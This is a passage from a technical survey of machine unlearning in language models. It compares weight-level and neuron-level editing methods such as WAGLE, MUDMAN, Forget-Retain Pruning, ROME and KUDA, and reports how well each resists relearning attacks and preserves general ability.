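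Here $\theta_i$ is the weight's value, and $g_i$ and $r_i$ are the gradients of the forget and retain losses at that weight. The first term estimates how sensitive the forget loss is to the weight's size, and the second corrects for the retain set. The constant $\gamma$ represents the curvature of the retain loss. WAGLE ranks the weights by the absolute value of $S_i$ and trains only the highest-ranked ones, using any of the usual losses.

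For TOFU and WMDP, Jia and colleagues set $\gamma$ to $10^{-6}$, which multiplies the second term by a million. The ranking then probably depends almost entirely on the product $r_i g_i$, so weights with large gradients on both sets rank highest. Among these, forgetting harms retained knowledge where the two gradients have opposite signs, but the ranking ignores signs, so it can't separate these weights from the harmless ones.

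WAGLE's mask worked best when it let training change between 80% and 95% of the weights. With 80% of Llama-2-7B's weights trainable, WAGLE selected a larger share of the weights in the MLPs and in attention's value and output matrices than in the query and key matrices.

The mask helped most with utility. On Zephyr-7B, unlearning hazardous knowledge with gradient difference lowered the MMLU score from 58.2% to 44.6% when training could change every weight, but only to 55.3% with WAGLE's mask. Accuracy on the hazardous questions was also slightly lower with the mask. That experiment did not include a random mask for comparison. In the TOFU experiment, the forgetting scores with gradient difference were close, at 0.535 for WAGLE, 0.516 for the whole model and 0.495 for random weights. In a later comparison, random selection did better than WAGLE. Jia and colleagues report no relearning test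 in their main experiments.

Unsurprisingly, a random mask comes close. Each weight in the mask contributes to forgetting in proportion to its squared gradient, so a random mask covering 80% of the weights slows forgetting by about a fifth, and a few more training steps make up the difference.

A controlled test in image classifiers supports the same conclusion. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) studied SalUn, an older method that trains only the weights with the largest forget gradients. They compared its mask with a random mask of the same size and with no mask, keeping the loss and the amount of training fixed. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, they could recover the forgotten class from the model's internal state equally well in all three cases, and about 52 percentage points better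 than from a model retrained without that class.

Before Habbati and colleagues applied any mask, the last layers already held about 92% of the squared forget gradient, so training changed mostly those layers whichever weights the mask allowed. They then froze the late layers and repeated the unlearning. The model still stopped naming the class it was meant to forget, but a simple classifier could still identify that class from the model's internal state. A whole class of images is a much broader target than a fact about one person, so the result may not carry over to language models. It does show that selecting weights by a plausible score can add nothing when ordinary training follows.

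### Deleting weights instead of neurons

The most direct comparison of single weights and neurons is in a short appendix passage of *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, by Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025). They tried to remove the ability to write Python from Pythia-14m, a model hundreds of times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B. In one attempt, they deleted the MLP neurons that were most active on code and least active on other text. In another, they deleted individual weights, scoring each by multiplying the activation entering it by the activation at its output. They call deleting weights "dramatically better" and conclude that neurons are not a fine enough unit.

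The passage gives no figures. It appears in a list of failed methods because ordinary gradient training was better at finding the right places to edit than either kind of deletion. The passage is a good reason to test weight-level deletion in larger models, but weak evidence that the method works there.

MUDMAN, the successful method from Sondej and colleagues, also selects single weights, but it trains them. At each step it updates a weight only if the forget and retain gradients there have the same sign, so that, to a first approximation, every update lowers both losses. Since the retain gradient from one batch of text is noisy, MUDMAN uses a running average of it. About half of the weights meet the sign condition. When Sondej and colleagues tuned the share of weights to update instead of using this condition, the best share was also around half.

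Sondej and colleagues tested MUDMAN on three small models by retraining them on the forget set, after rejecting any run that damaged the model's general abilities too much. In the test on hazardous biology, for example, MMLU accuracy could fall by at most one point. The sign mask accounted for most of MUDMAN's advantage over TAR, an earlier method that also trains against a simulated attacker. This is better evidence for selecting weights than WAGLE's results, because the tests measured how much of the unlearning survived relearning. But Sondej and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use a held-out relearning test.

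The best matrix to edit was each MLP's gate matrix, or the first matrix in models without a gate. Sondej and colleagues suggest this is because these matrices can switch a neuron off, and an inactive neuron's weights get almost no gradient during training. Switching neurons off could slow relearning, but it is close to shallow unlearning because each neuron's value vector keeps its content.

### Forget-Retain Pruning

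In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) delete weights from larger models and test how well the deletion lasts. Their method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), needs no training. In each matrix, weight $W_{ij}$ connects input channel $j$ (the $j$-th number in the input vector) to output $i$.

FRP first runs the original model on forget text and on retain text and records how strongly each channel fires, as $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$. It then gives each weight two importance values:

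$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \varepsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f + \varepsilon}$$

$F_{ij}$ is high for a large weight whose channel fires mostly on forget text, and $R_{ij}$ is high for a large weight whose channel fires mostly on retain text. The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Within each row $i$, FRP replaces the values by their ranks, with the largest value getting the highest rank, and combines them:

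$$S_{ij} = \text{rank}(F_{ij}) - \beta\,\text{rank}(R_{ij}) + \lambda\,\text{rank}(|W_{ij}|)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily a weight is penalised for its importance to the retain set, and $\lambda$ raises the scores of large weights, since deleting a tiny one changes little. FRP then sets the highest-scoring fraction $\rho$ of the weights in each row to zero.

Here is a row of four invented weights, with $\beta = 0.5$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\rho = 25\%$:

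| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of weight | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Channel activation, forget text | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Channel activation, retain text | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| $F$ (rank) | 0.20 (1) | 1.50 (3) | 2.00 (4) | 0.40 (2) |
| $R$ (rank) | 3.20 (4) | 0.17 (2) | 0.005 (1) | 0.40 (3) |
| Rank by size | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Score $S$ | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

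FRP deletes weight 2. Weight 3 has a higher $F$ because its channel fires twenty times as strongly on forget text as on retain text, but the weight is small. With $\lambda = 0$, weight 3 would score 3.5 and weight 2 would score 2.0, so FRP would delete weight 3 instead.

The published experiments don't quite match this formula. In an ablation, deleting the weights with the highest $F$ reduced the model's utility to zero, and a bonus for large weights should only make that worse. In the appendix, the version that worked adds a weight's rank by activation ratio $x_j^f / x_j^r$ alone to 0.05 times its rank by size. That rule would delete weight 3, which scores 4.05, instead of weight 2, which scores 3.15. The main results also use the label $\beta = 0$ for what the appendix labels $\beta = 0.05$. The results below probably come from the appendix's rule.

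All the weights that read from one channel share the same activation ratio, so if FRP ranked weights by that ratio alone, it would select the same channels in every row. In the last matrix of an MLP, each channel is a neuron's activation, so deleting its weights from every row would delete the neuron's whole value vector. FRP differs from a neuron edit there only because the size term makes its selection vary between rows.

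### Why the deleted weights stay near zero

Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect the deletions to last. When an attacker retrains the model, the gradient for a weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\, x_j$$

where $\delta_i$ is the gradient of the loss at output $i$ and $x_j$ is the activation of the weight's input channel. Suppose that $\delta_i$ is 0.2 and the channel's activation is 3 on forget text but 0.01 on retain text. The gradient is 0.6 on forget text and 0.002 on retain text, so a step of training on retain text moves the weight 300 times less. The weight is practically *inert* under that attack. If the attacker has forget text, the channel fires again and the weight gets its full gradient, so the protection disappears.

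Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument holds only for small steps. The argument also covers only the deleted weights, so the model may still recover the fact through other weights.

The inert-weight argument is weakened further because the attacks use AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. A gradient that is 300 times smaller but consistent can therefore produce a step of nearly the same length. The argument fits plain gradient descent best, since it doesn't rescale gradients this way. But in the one setting where Chen and colleagues tried plain gradient descent, it recovered almost nothing, whichever method it was used against.

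A simpler explanation is that the attacks were too short to rebuild the weights. In the main setting, FRP deletes 3% of the MLP weights, or about 24 million in Llama-3.2-1B. The total distance that Chen and colleagues report implies that a typical deleted weight had a size of about 0.023. One pass over 3,600 retain examples in batches of 32 takes about 113 steps. At the attack's learning rate of $10^{-5}$, AdamW can move a weight by roughly 0.001 in that many steps. Even a weight with a strong gradient would regain only about a twentieth of its former size, so most of any recovery has to come from other weights.

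The results only partly fit the inert-weight argument. On the 1B model, extraction strength after FRP rose by an average of 0.024 when the attacker retrained on retain text, 0.015 with forget text and 0.049 with both. Adding forget text to retain text strengthened the attack, but retraining on forget text alone was the weakest attack, perhaps because the forget set is small and so gives fewer training steps.

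### Recovery and utility on TOFU

Chen and colleagues compared FRP with Selective Pruning, the neuron-deletion method from Pochinkov and Schoots, and with the usual training methods. The table shows the rise in extraction strength, averaged over those three attacks and three sizes of forget set, and the utility before the attack. The first row is a model that never saw the forget set, so its rise shows how much a model learns from the attack alone.

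| Method | Llama-3.2-1B, rise | 1B, utility | Llama-3.2-3B, rise | 3B, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the forget set | 0.008 | 0.596 | 0.016 | 0.658 |
| FRP, stronger setting | 0.029 | 0.384 | 0.049 | 0.499 |
| FRP, gentler setting | 0.058 | 0.494 | 0.058 | 0.555 |
| Selective Pruning (neurons) | 0.079 | 0.486 | 0.204 | 0.589 |
| NPO | 0.122 | 0.487 | 0.106 | 0.663 |
| Gradient difference | 0.198 | 0.498 | 0.267 | 0.584 |
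| RMU (layers) | 0.420 | 0.561 | 0.284 | 0.664 |

The fairest comparison is on the 1B model, where four of the edits left utility at about 0.49. Of these, the gentler FRP edit allowed the least recovery, followed by Selective Pruning, NPO and gradient difference. RMU kept more utility but allowed far more recovery. Finer edits are therefore not always easier to undo.

On the 3B model, Selective Pruning did worse than NPO on both recovery and utility, so deleting neurons is not reliably more durable than training the whole model. FRP still allowed the least recovery, but the gentler FRP edit had a utility of 0.555, compared with 0.663 for NPO. A developer who needed utility above 0.6 could not have used either FRP edit.

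The most useful comparison of editing weights and editing neurons comes from the 1B model with 10% of the authors to forget. Deleting 1% of the MLP weights with FRP left a utility of 0.520 and an extraction strength of 0.107, which rose by 0.041 after retraining on retain text. Selective Pruning, which deleted 5% of the neurons, left lower utility (0.499) and more of the forgotten text (0.131), and its extraction strength rose more after retraining (by 0.069). The two methods also rank their targets differently, so editing weights instead of neurons may not explain the whole difference.

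On news articles from MUSE, FRP's advantage over Selective Pruning nearly disappeared. After retraining on retain text, extraction strength rose by 0.067 with FRP and by 0.072 with Selective Pruning. FRP also had lower utility, at 0.379 compared with 0.432. Chen and colleagues used a single random seed and did not test deleting the same number of weights at random.

The stronger FRP edit reduced the 1B model's utility by about a third, and training on retain text recovered little of that loss. After this training, the models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO and RMU all returned to a utility of about 0.60, while the FRP model reached only 0.464. Deleted weights that had supported retained knowledge seem to be as hard to replace as the other deleted weights.

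A longer attack on the 1B model shows how far the protection goes. This time the attacker retrained on forget and retain text together, and Chen and colleagues used different versions of the NPO and RMU models:

| Extraction strength | Utility before attack | Before attack | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the forget set | 0.593 | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.126 | 0.365 |
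| FRP | 0.405 | 0.062 | 0.120 | 0.318 | 0.752 |
| NPO | 0.568 | 0.085 | 0.137 | 0.404 | 0.820 |
| RMU | 0.581 | 0.035 | 0.461 | 0.936 | 0.999 |

After one epoch of relearning, extraction strength had risen by 0.058 with FRP and by 0.052 with this version of NPO, which had also kept far more utility. In later epochs, FRP resisted relearning modestly better. By the tenth epoch, most of the text could be extracted again from every unlearned model. Some of that was new learning, since the model that had never seen the forget set also reached an extraction strength of 0.365.

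### The cost on a larger model

FRP's cost is also visible outside TOFU. Chen and colleagues removed hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from Qwen2.5-14B and retrained it on retain text:

| Accuracy (%) | WMDP cybersecurity, unlearned | After retraining | MMLU, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 | 58.1 | 78.8 |
| FRP | 42.9 | 41.7 | 66.8 |
| Selective Pruning | 51.5 | 51.3 | 76.4 |
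| RMU | 47.9 | 55.2 | 78.2 |
| Gradient difference | 24.5 | 27.5 | 72.6 |

FRP lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by 15 points and the MMLU score by 12, from 78.8% to 66.8%. None of the hazardous knowledge returned after the attack, but the attack used no forget text, and FRP should resist attacks of that kind if the inert-weight argument is right. Selective Pruning, which had removed less, also showed no recovery.

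Chen and colleagues exclude gradient difference from their ranking as degenerate. The exclusion is hard to justify on these figures, because the gradient difference model scored higher on MMLU than the FRP model and stayed close to chance on the hazardous questions after retraining. It may have been damaged in a way that multiple-choice tests don't detect. If it wasn't, training the whole model worked better here than deleting selected weights.

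### Predicting recovery without an attack

If an edit's durability depends on where it is made and how large it is, a developer could estimate that durability from the weights alone. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), proposed that durability depends on how far the edit moves the weights. They unlearned unusual training images from small image classifiers, then retrained the classifiers on only the retain set. With several unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten images rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, while a model trained from scratch without those images stayed at 50%.

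The methods that resisted relearning best had generally moved the weights furthest, as measured by $\lVert \theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}} \rVert_2$. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore designed edits to increase this distance. One of them adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set to repair the damage. These edits resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, but the most resistant ones also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

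Distance can mislead because ruining a model also moves its weights a long way. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the MLP weights of Qwen2.5-14B until the distance nearly matched FRP's. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, so there was almost nothing to relearn. Judged by distance, however, the model would have seemed about as robust as FRP's.

Their alternative, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), measures where the weights moved. Let $D$ be the list of squared changes to the weights, and $F$ and $R$ the importance values that FRP uses. Then

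$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

The cosine measures how closely two lists share a pattern, regardless of their overall magnitude. FRAG is high when the largest changes fall on weights that matter for the forget set, and near zero when changes fall equally on those weights and the rest. On Qwen, noise scored 0.0039 and FRP scored 0.0920. Computing FRAG took 25 seconds on the 1B model, compared with about half an hour for a short attack.

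Chen and colleagues tested both predictors on 30 unlearned TOFU models by computing each one's rank correlation with recovery, which would be −1 if models with higher scores always recovered less. The correlation was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. Because FRP builds on the same importance values, they also computed the correlations without the FRP models and got −0.74 and −0.10.

FRAG's advantage may be smaller than this. Chen and colleagues list scores and recoveries for each 1B model, and these values reproduce the correlations they report for distance but not those for FRAG. For FRAG, they report a correlation of −0.92 across the 1B models, but the listed values give between −0.6 and −0.7, depending on how ties between rounded scores are broken. Without the FRP models, they report −0.85, but the listed values give between −0.2 and −0.4.

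FRAG is also poor at ranking methods that train all or most of the weights. On the 1B model, it gave them average scores between 0.000 and 0.004, compared with 0.393 for Selective Pruning and 3.159 for FRP. Among these methods, RMU had the highest score and the most recovery, and NPO had the lowest score and the least recovery. On the 3B model, Selective Pruning scored hundreds of times higher than NPO and recovered more. Chen and colleagues accept that FRAG mainly separates selective edits from diffuse ones. FRAG scored the gradient difference model on Qwen at only 0.004, and retraining that model recovered three points.

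Ataee and Triantafillou used another diagnostic, TRIAGE, to measure how much unlearning changed the squared gradient of each weight. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU changed these by 7.1% for forget text, 6.0% for related text that the model should keep, and 0.2% for general text, so they class its effect as partly localised. Yet the RMU model regained 27 points in their relearning test, which shows that concentrating the effect on the right subject did not make it hard to reverse.

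## Using localisation signals from model editing to choose the target

Most of the scores described so far are based on gradients or activations. They show that part of a model responds to forget-set text, but not that the answer depends on it. Model-editing researchers test this more directly by intervening on one part at a time and seeing how the answer changes. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, the best-known version of this test.

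### Causal tracing step by step

Take the prompt "Paris is the capital of", with the answer "France". Tracing needs three kinds of run:

1. Clean run. Give the model the prompt, and record its internal states at every layer and token, along with the probability of the answer's first token.
2. Corrupted run. Add random noise to the vectors that represent "Paris", so that the model can no longer answer well. Record the new, lower probability $p^*$.
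3. Restored run. Keep the noise, but put one internal state back to its value from the clean run. Record the probability $p^*_{c,\ell,i}$, where $c$ is the component (attention, MLP or the whole layer), $\ell$ the layer and $i$ the token. Repeat this for every combination.

Fang and colleagues, who use tracing to choose layers in their method KUDA, average the improvement over $B$ prompts of $T$ tokens each:

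$$\text{CE}_c^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{B\,T} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \big(p^*_{c,\ell,i} - p^*\big)$$

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run. If restoring the MLP output of layer 5 at one token raises the probability to 0.35, the effect at that token is 0.30. If the prompt has six tokens and restoring the other five does nothing, the layer's average effect is only 0.05.

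A high score means that the layer's restored state contains enough information to recover the answer. But the layer may only be passing on information from earlier layers, so a high score doesn't prove that the layer's weights store the fact.

Tracing is slow because a six-token prompt in a 32-layer model needs 384 restored runs to cover attention and MLPs. Fang and colleagues took about three hours on two GPUs to trace 1,000 factual statements through Llama-3.1-8B. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted states by a gradient, so it can score all the states at once.

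The result also depends on which token the experimenter looks at, so the same tracing runs can suggest two different locations for a fact. In *ZeroUnlearn*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced several models and found that the MLPs with the largest effect at the last token of the subject were often in the early layers. At the last token of the whole prompt, where the model is about to answer, the largest effects were in later layers.

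### How ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit a layer

Once tracing has picked a layer, the editing methods change the last matrix of its MLP, $W$. The columns of $W$ are the layer's value vectors, so the MLP's output is $Wh$, where $h$ is the vector of the neurons' activations.

ROME, the editor from Meng and colleagues' 2022 paper, changes one fact at a time. It records the activations $h_*$ at the last token of the subject, averaged over several random prefixes so that the edit does not depend on one context. A short optimisation then finds an output $u_*$ that would make the model give the new answer. Finally, ROME changes the matrix so that $h_*$ produces $u_*$:

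$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{(u_* - W h_*)\,(C^{-1} h_*)^\top}{h_*^\top C^{-1} h_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records which activations tend to occur together in ordinary text, and it steers the change away from common patterns. Multiplying $W_{\text{new}}$ by $h_*$ gives exactly $u_*$. For any other activations $h$, the output receives only a share of the correction:

$$\text{share}(h) = \frac{h_*^\top C^{-1} h}{h_*^\top C^{-1} h_*}$$

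An unrelated prompt should have a share near 0, so the edit barely affects it. But if a rewording of the original question produces activations with a share of 0.4, the edit applies at only 40% strength and the model may still give the old answer.

MEMIT extends this to thousands of facts and spreads the change over several layers. Let the columns of $H_f$ hold the activations for the facts to change, those of $U$ the desired outputs, and those of $H_0$ the activations for knowledge to keep. In each layer, MEMIT looks for a change $\Delta$ that minimises

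$$\lVert (W + \Delta) H_f - U \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta H_0 \rVert^2$$

The first term fits the new answers and the second penalises any effect on the rest. AlphaEdit replaces this compromise with a constraint that allows only changes for which $\Delta H_0$ is close to zero.

Treated as a mask, each of these edits covers a full matrix, which has 58.7 million weights in Llama-3.1-8B. ROME can change all of them, but only through a rank-one update. The update formula determines nearly everything about the edit except the layer, which is chosen by tracing.

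### Tracing scores and the best layer to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing scores barely predict which layer is best to edit. Editing methods could change a fact at layers other than those where tracing had located it.

This makes sense because tracing tests whether a layer's state is enough to restore an answer, while an edit only has to override the answer somewhere on its way to the output, and many layers lie on that path. That is a problem for unlearning, because being able to override a fact easily at some layer is weak evidence that the fact is stored there.

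In two later unlearning studies, the layers with the highest tracing scores were again poor choices for editing. In KUDA's tests on Zephyr-7B, layers 3 to 6 had the highest MLP scores, but training them removed little of the hazardous knowledge and badly damaged the model's general ability. Training layers 6 to 9 worked well. Lin and colleagues found that editing the early layers where tracing peaked harmed their Llama models, so they edited middle layers instead. Both groups used tracing to narrow the search, then chose layers based on trial edits, even when the results conflicted with tracing.

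### Editors used directly as unlearners

An editor can serve as an unlearning method if the new answer it gives the model is a refusal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, compared five editors used this way with four common unlearning methods. One dataset contained real-world facts that the models had learned in pretraining, and the researchers removed 40 of them. The other contained questions and answers about invented contracts, which the researchers had taught the models by fine-tuning, and they removed 20 of these.

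The table shows how much of the correct answer the models' responses contained, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the forget-set score, then the retain-set score. Before unlearning, the models scored 0.82 (Llama-2) and 0.86 (Mistral) on the facts, and 1.00 on the contracts. DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer, and WISE is an editing method that keeps its changes in a side memory.

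| Forget / retain | Llama-2-7B, facts | Mistral-7B, facts | Llama-2-7B, contracts | Mistral-7B, contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.76 |
| DPO | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.06 |
| ROME | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.05 / 0.36 |
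| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.12 |

Li and colleagues conclude that WISE and AlphaEdit are strong baselines, especially for pretrained knowledge. The table supports this for Llama-2, where AlphaEdit removed more than gradient difference and kept more of the retained facts, but not for Mistral. An editor comes first in only one of the four settings on their summary score, which adds the retain score to one minus the forget score. Gradient difference has an advantage, though, because it trains on retained examples and the editors do not.

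ROME badly damaged both models, which Li and colleagues attribute to the number of edits, since each one shifts the weights a little further. The same refusal can answer many questions, so they joined several questions into one and edited them together. Merging 80 facts into 16 groups of five raised ROME's summary score on Llama-2 to 1.62, slightly above gradient difference (1.60) and close to AlphaEdit (1.64).

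Yet ROME had almost no effect when Lin and colleagues tried to use it to remove 1,000 facts from Llama-3.2-3B. The average probability of the original answers fell only from 22.1% to 21.9%, while MEMIT lowered it to 13.8% and AlphaEdit to 1.4%. ROME can therefore fail at unlearning either by ruining the model or by barely changing it, depending on how experimenters apply it.

Rewording the questions brought some of the answers back. On Llama-2, the forget score for real-world facts rose from 0.08 to 0.14 after AlphaEdit and from 0.28 to 0.46 after WISE. Researchers also reported in 2026 that splitting the same text into different tokens can bring edited facts back. This may be because ROME's formula ties the edit to the activations at one token, and a different split can change those activations and therefore how much of the correction the prompt receives.

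These tests do not change the model's weights. Li and colleagues include no relearning test in their main experiments. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did run one, and retraining fully undid the edits that MEMIT and AlphaEdit had made to Llama-3.1-8B. WISE may be even easier to undo, because an attacker with access to the weights could try removing the side memory.

### Fact lookup and output tracing

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024, a different group from the one behind KUnBR) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the problem is what tracing measures. They build on interpretability research that divides factual recall into two stages. In the first, called fact lookup, the model processes a subject such as an athlete's name, and MLPs in the early layers add facts about that athlete, including the sport, to the internal state. In the second, later attention heads and MLPs extract the requested attribute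 and turn it into an answer.

Causal tracing and attribution patching both score a component by its effect on the final answer, so Guo and colleagues call them *output tracing*. They expected these scores to be highest in the extraction stage, which many facts share and which strongly affects the output. Unlearning there would stop the model from using the fact to answer but leave the fact in its internal state, so another prompt or some retraining could recover it.

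They located the lookup layers differently. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a dataset of 1,567 athletes to predict which of three sports each athlete plays from the model's internal state after each layer. Accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they targeted the MLPs in those layers.

Probes need a small set of possible answers, which the general facts in the CounterFact dataset do not have. There, Guo and colleagues used path patching, which measures the effect of one component through one particular connection:

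1. Find the attention heads and MLPs that act directly on the answer. These form the extraction stage.
2. Find the MLPs whose output matters most to those extraction components. These form the lookup stage.

This second search reveals lookup MLPs even if they have little direct effect on the answer. ALMPU, a separate unlearning method, also uses attention heads to help choose its target.

On CounterFact, the two kinds of localisation selected very different weights. Attribution patching covered 60% of the weights in the extraction MLPs and 9% of those in the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing covered 30% and 36% respectively, so it did find part of the lookup stage. This helps reconcile the experiment with Fang and colleagues' tracing result, which identified early layers.

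### Unlearning in the lookup layers

Guo and colleagues compared the targets in all three models. They chose the cut-off for each method so that output tracing, fact lookup and a random selection contained the same number of weights, and they trained every target with the same type of loss. Most of their tasks replaced the right answer with a wrong one, but in one they simply made the model forget which athletes played basketball:

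| Accuracy after unlearning | Original question | Multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.995 | 0.613 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.998 | 0.611 |
| Attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 | 1.000 | 0.602 |
| Random components | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.980 | 0.612 |
| All MLPs | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.994 | 0.606 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.985 | 0.595 |

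After the edit guided by attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport in the original format, but it chose the right sport 77% of the time in a multiple-choice question. It did so much less often after the lookup edit. The same was true of the edits to the whole model and to all MLPs, although those two could change more weights.

The relearning test used another task, in which the researchers had edited models to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 randomly chosen athletes. They retrained each model on the true sports of half of these athletes, using low-rank adapters on all its linear matrices, and tested it on the other half. As much as 63% of the forgotten information returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after fact-lookup edits.

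Only this task could show whether the choice of target affects relearning. Another task changed every basketball player's sport to golf. Teaching the model that half of them play basketball reveals the answer for the rest, so accuracy returned to 100% whichever target was edited. The facts in the CounterFact tasks are independent, but no edited model regained more than 7% accuracy, so the targets could hardly differ.

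The gap between 63% and 20% is too large for the small test sets to explain. Each has only 8 athletes (half of 16) or 32 (half of 64), but if the six combinations of model and set size are independent, the sampling error of an average near 50% is about 6 points. The lower figure is harder to interpret. Random guessing among three sports would be right a third of the time, so if the 20% is an accuracy, the retrained model still tended to give the wrong sports it had learned in editing. That doesn't show whether the true ones remain in the weights.

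Probes give some evidence on that point. After causal tracing edits, a probe could read the edited athletes' true sport from the early layers almost perfectly. After lookup edits, it could read the true sport least often, and it detected the new, false sport earlier in the network.

But the controls weaken the case for lookup layers. In the same relearning test, Guo and colleagues describe the whole-model edit, the all-MLP edit and both random selections as "competitive" with fact lookup. The experiment is therefore good evidence that output tracing can pick a target that works worse than editing without localisation, but much weaker evidence that the lookup layers are a better target than a broad one. The lookup layers' advantage over the broad edits appears mainly on multiple-choice questions.

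Guo and colleagues also tried learning a mask that set selected weights to zero, instead of training the weights. With about 6 million weights set to zero, the mask for the whole model removed 1.3% of the weights in the extraction heads but only 0.1% of those in the lookup MLPs. They take this as a sign that unlearning tends to target extraction components when it is free to edit any part of the model. The pattern is clear for attention heads but faint for MLPs, where the same mask removed 0.12% of the extraction weights, hardly more than in the lookup stage.

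### Tracing once to choose a band of layers

Newer methods use localisation to choose a broad region and then train within it. KUDA traces a model once, on general factual statements, and reuses the result for every later request. Fang and colleagues justify the reuse with traces on Harry Potter questions and BBC news, which gave high scores to roughly the same early layers. Reusing one trace is convenient, but it locates where the model handles facts in general and gives no information specific to the forget set.

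From the scores, KUDA picks four consecutive layers:

1. Take the ten layers with the highest MLP scores and put them in order of depth.
2. Start at the sixth of them and form a window of four layers around it, one before and two after.
3. Accept the window if more than half of its layers are among the ten. Otherwise move to the next candidate, closer to the output.

If the ten layers were 2 to 11, the sixth would be layer 7 and the window would be layers 6 to 9. By starting in the middle of the list, KUDA avoids the earliest layers, which score well but give poor unlearning results when edited.

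Those are the layers KUDA trains in Zephyr-7B. They overlap with layers 5 to 7, which RMU's developers found by trial alone, so tracing mostly confirmed a region already known to work. Fang and colleagues found that any choice within layers 4 to 9 gave similar results. Training middle layers (12 to 15) or late ones (21 to 24) did not remove the knowledge effectively.

When Fang and colleagues trained not only the last MLP matrices in this window but also the attention matrices that determine what information a token takes from earlier ones, Zephyr's MMLU score fell from 57.1% to 33.1%, and the model forgot less. On Qwen3-8B, the score fell from 68.9% to 45.8% with almost no gain in forgetting. These results are stronger evidence for leaving attention out than the tracing scores, because they measure the damage directly.

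KUDA lowered Zephyr's average accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions from 51.6% to 28.0%. Accuracy was 27.5% when the weights were stored at 4 bits, and the method also withstood a prompt attack that recovered knowledge from RMU models. But Fang and colleagues ran no relearning test. This is a serious gap because RMU, which disturbs internal states in a similar way, has often done badly under retraining.

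ZeroUnlearn also traces a model once, but it edits three MLP layers with a formula instead of ordinary training. It multiplies the last MLP matrix by a matrix $D$, giving $W_{\text{new}} = DW$. Lin and colleagues choose $D$ so that the layer's new outputs are orthogonal to its old outputs for the forgotten facts, and prompts for those facts lead to an end-of-text token.

Because $D$ acts on everything the layer produces, it removes those directions for all inputs, including unrelated ones. Unlearning 50 facts removes at most 50 of the 4,096 directions in Llama-3.1-8B's internal state, or 1.2%. Unlearning 1,000 could remove 24%. On Llama-3.2-3B, going from 50 facts to 1,000 raised the average remaining probability of the original answers from 0.4% to 6.7% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Lin and colleagues therefore offer a second version for large requests that also changes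 $W$ and protects other knowledge the way AlphaEdit does.

With that second version, the original answers to 1,000 CounterFact-style statements fell from 22.1% to zero, but accuracy on neighbouring facts dropped from 20.6% to 12.4%. Forgetting was much weaker on ZsRE, a question-answering set, where the average probability of the original answers fell only from 33.8% to 25.3%.

Lin and colleagues also report no relearning test, which would be especially useful given the layers they chose. They passed over the early peak in their Llama models and edited the layers where the effect at the prompt's last token was highest. If Guo and colleagues are right about the two stages, a model extracts a fact in those layers after looking it up in earlier ones. Editing the later layers would protect general ability, as Lin and colleagues found, but could leave the fact intact in the earlier ones.

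### Searching from layers to modules to weights

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, continue the search below the level of the layer. Their method, LOCUS, starts with pairs of prompts on the same topic, one hazardous and one harmless. For each part of the model it runs two tests. Replacing the part's state on the hazardous prompt with its state on the harmless one shows whether the model needs it. Doing the reverse shows whether the part can supply the missing ability. With $s$ for the margin by which the model prefers the correct answer, the score is

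$$C_\ell = \big[s(\text{hazardous}) - s(\text{hazardous, harmless state at } \ell)\big] + \beta\,\big[s(\text{harmless, hazardous state at } \ell) - s(\text{harmless})\big]$$

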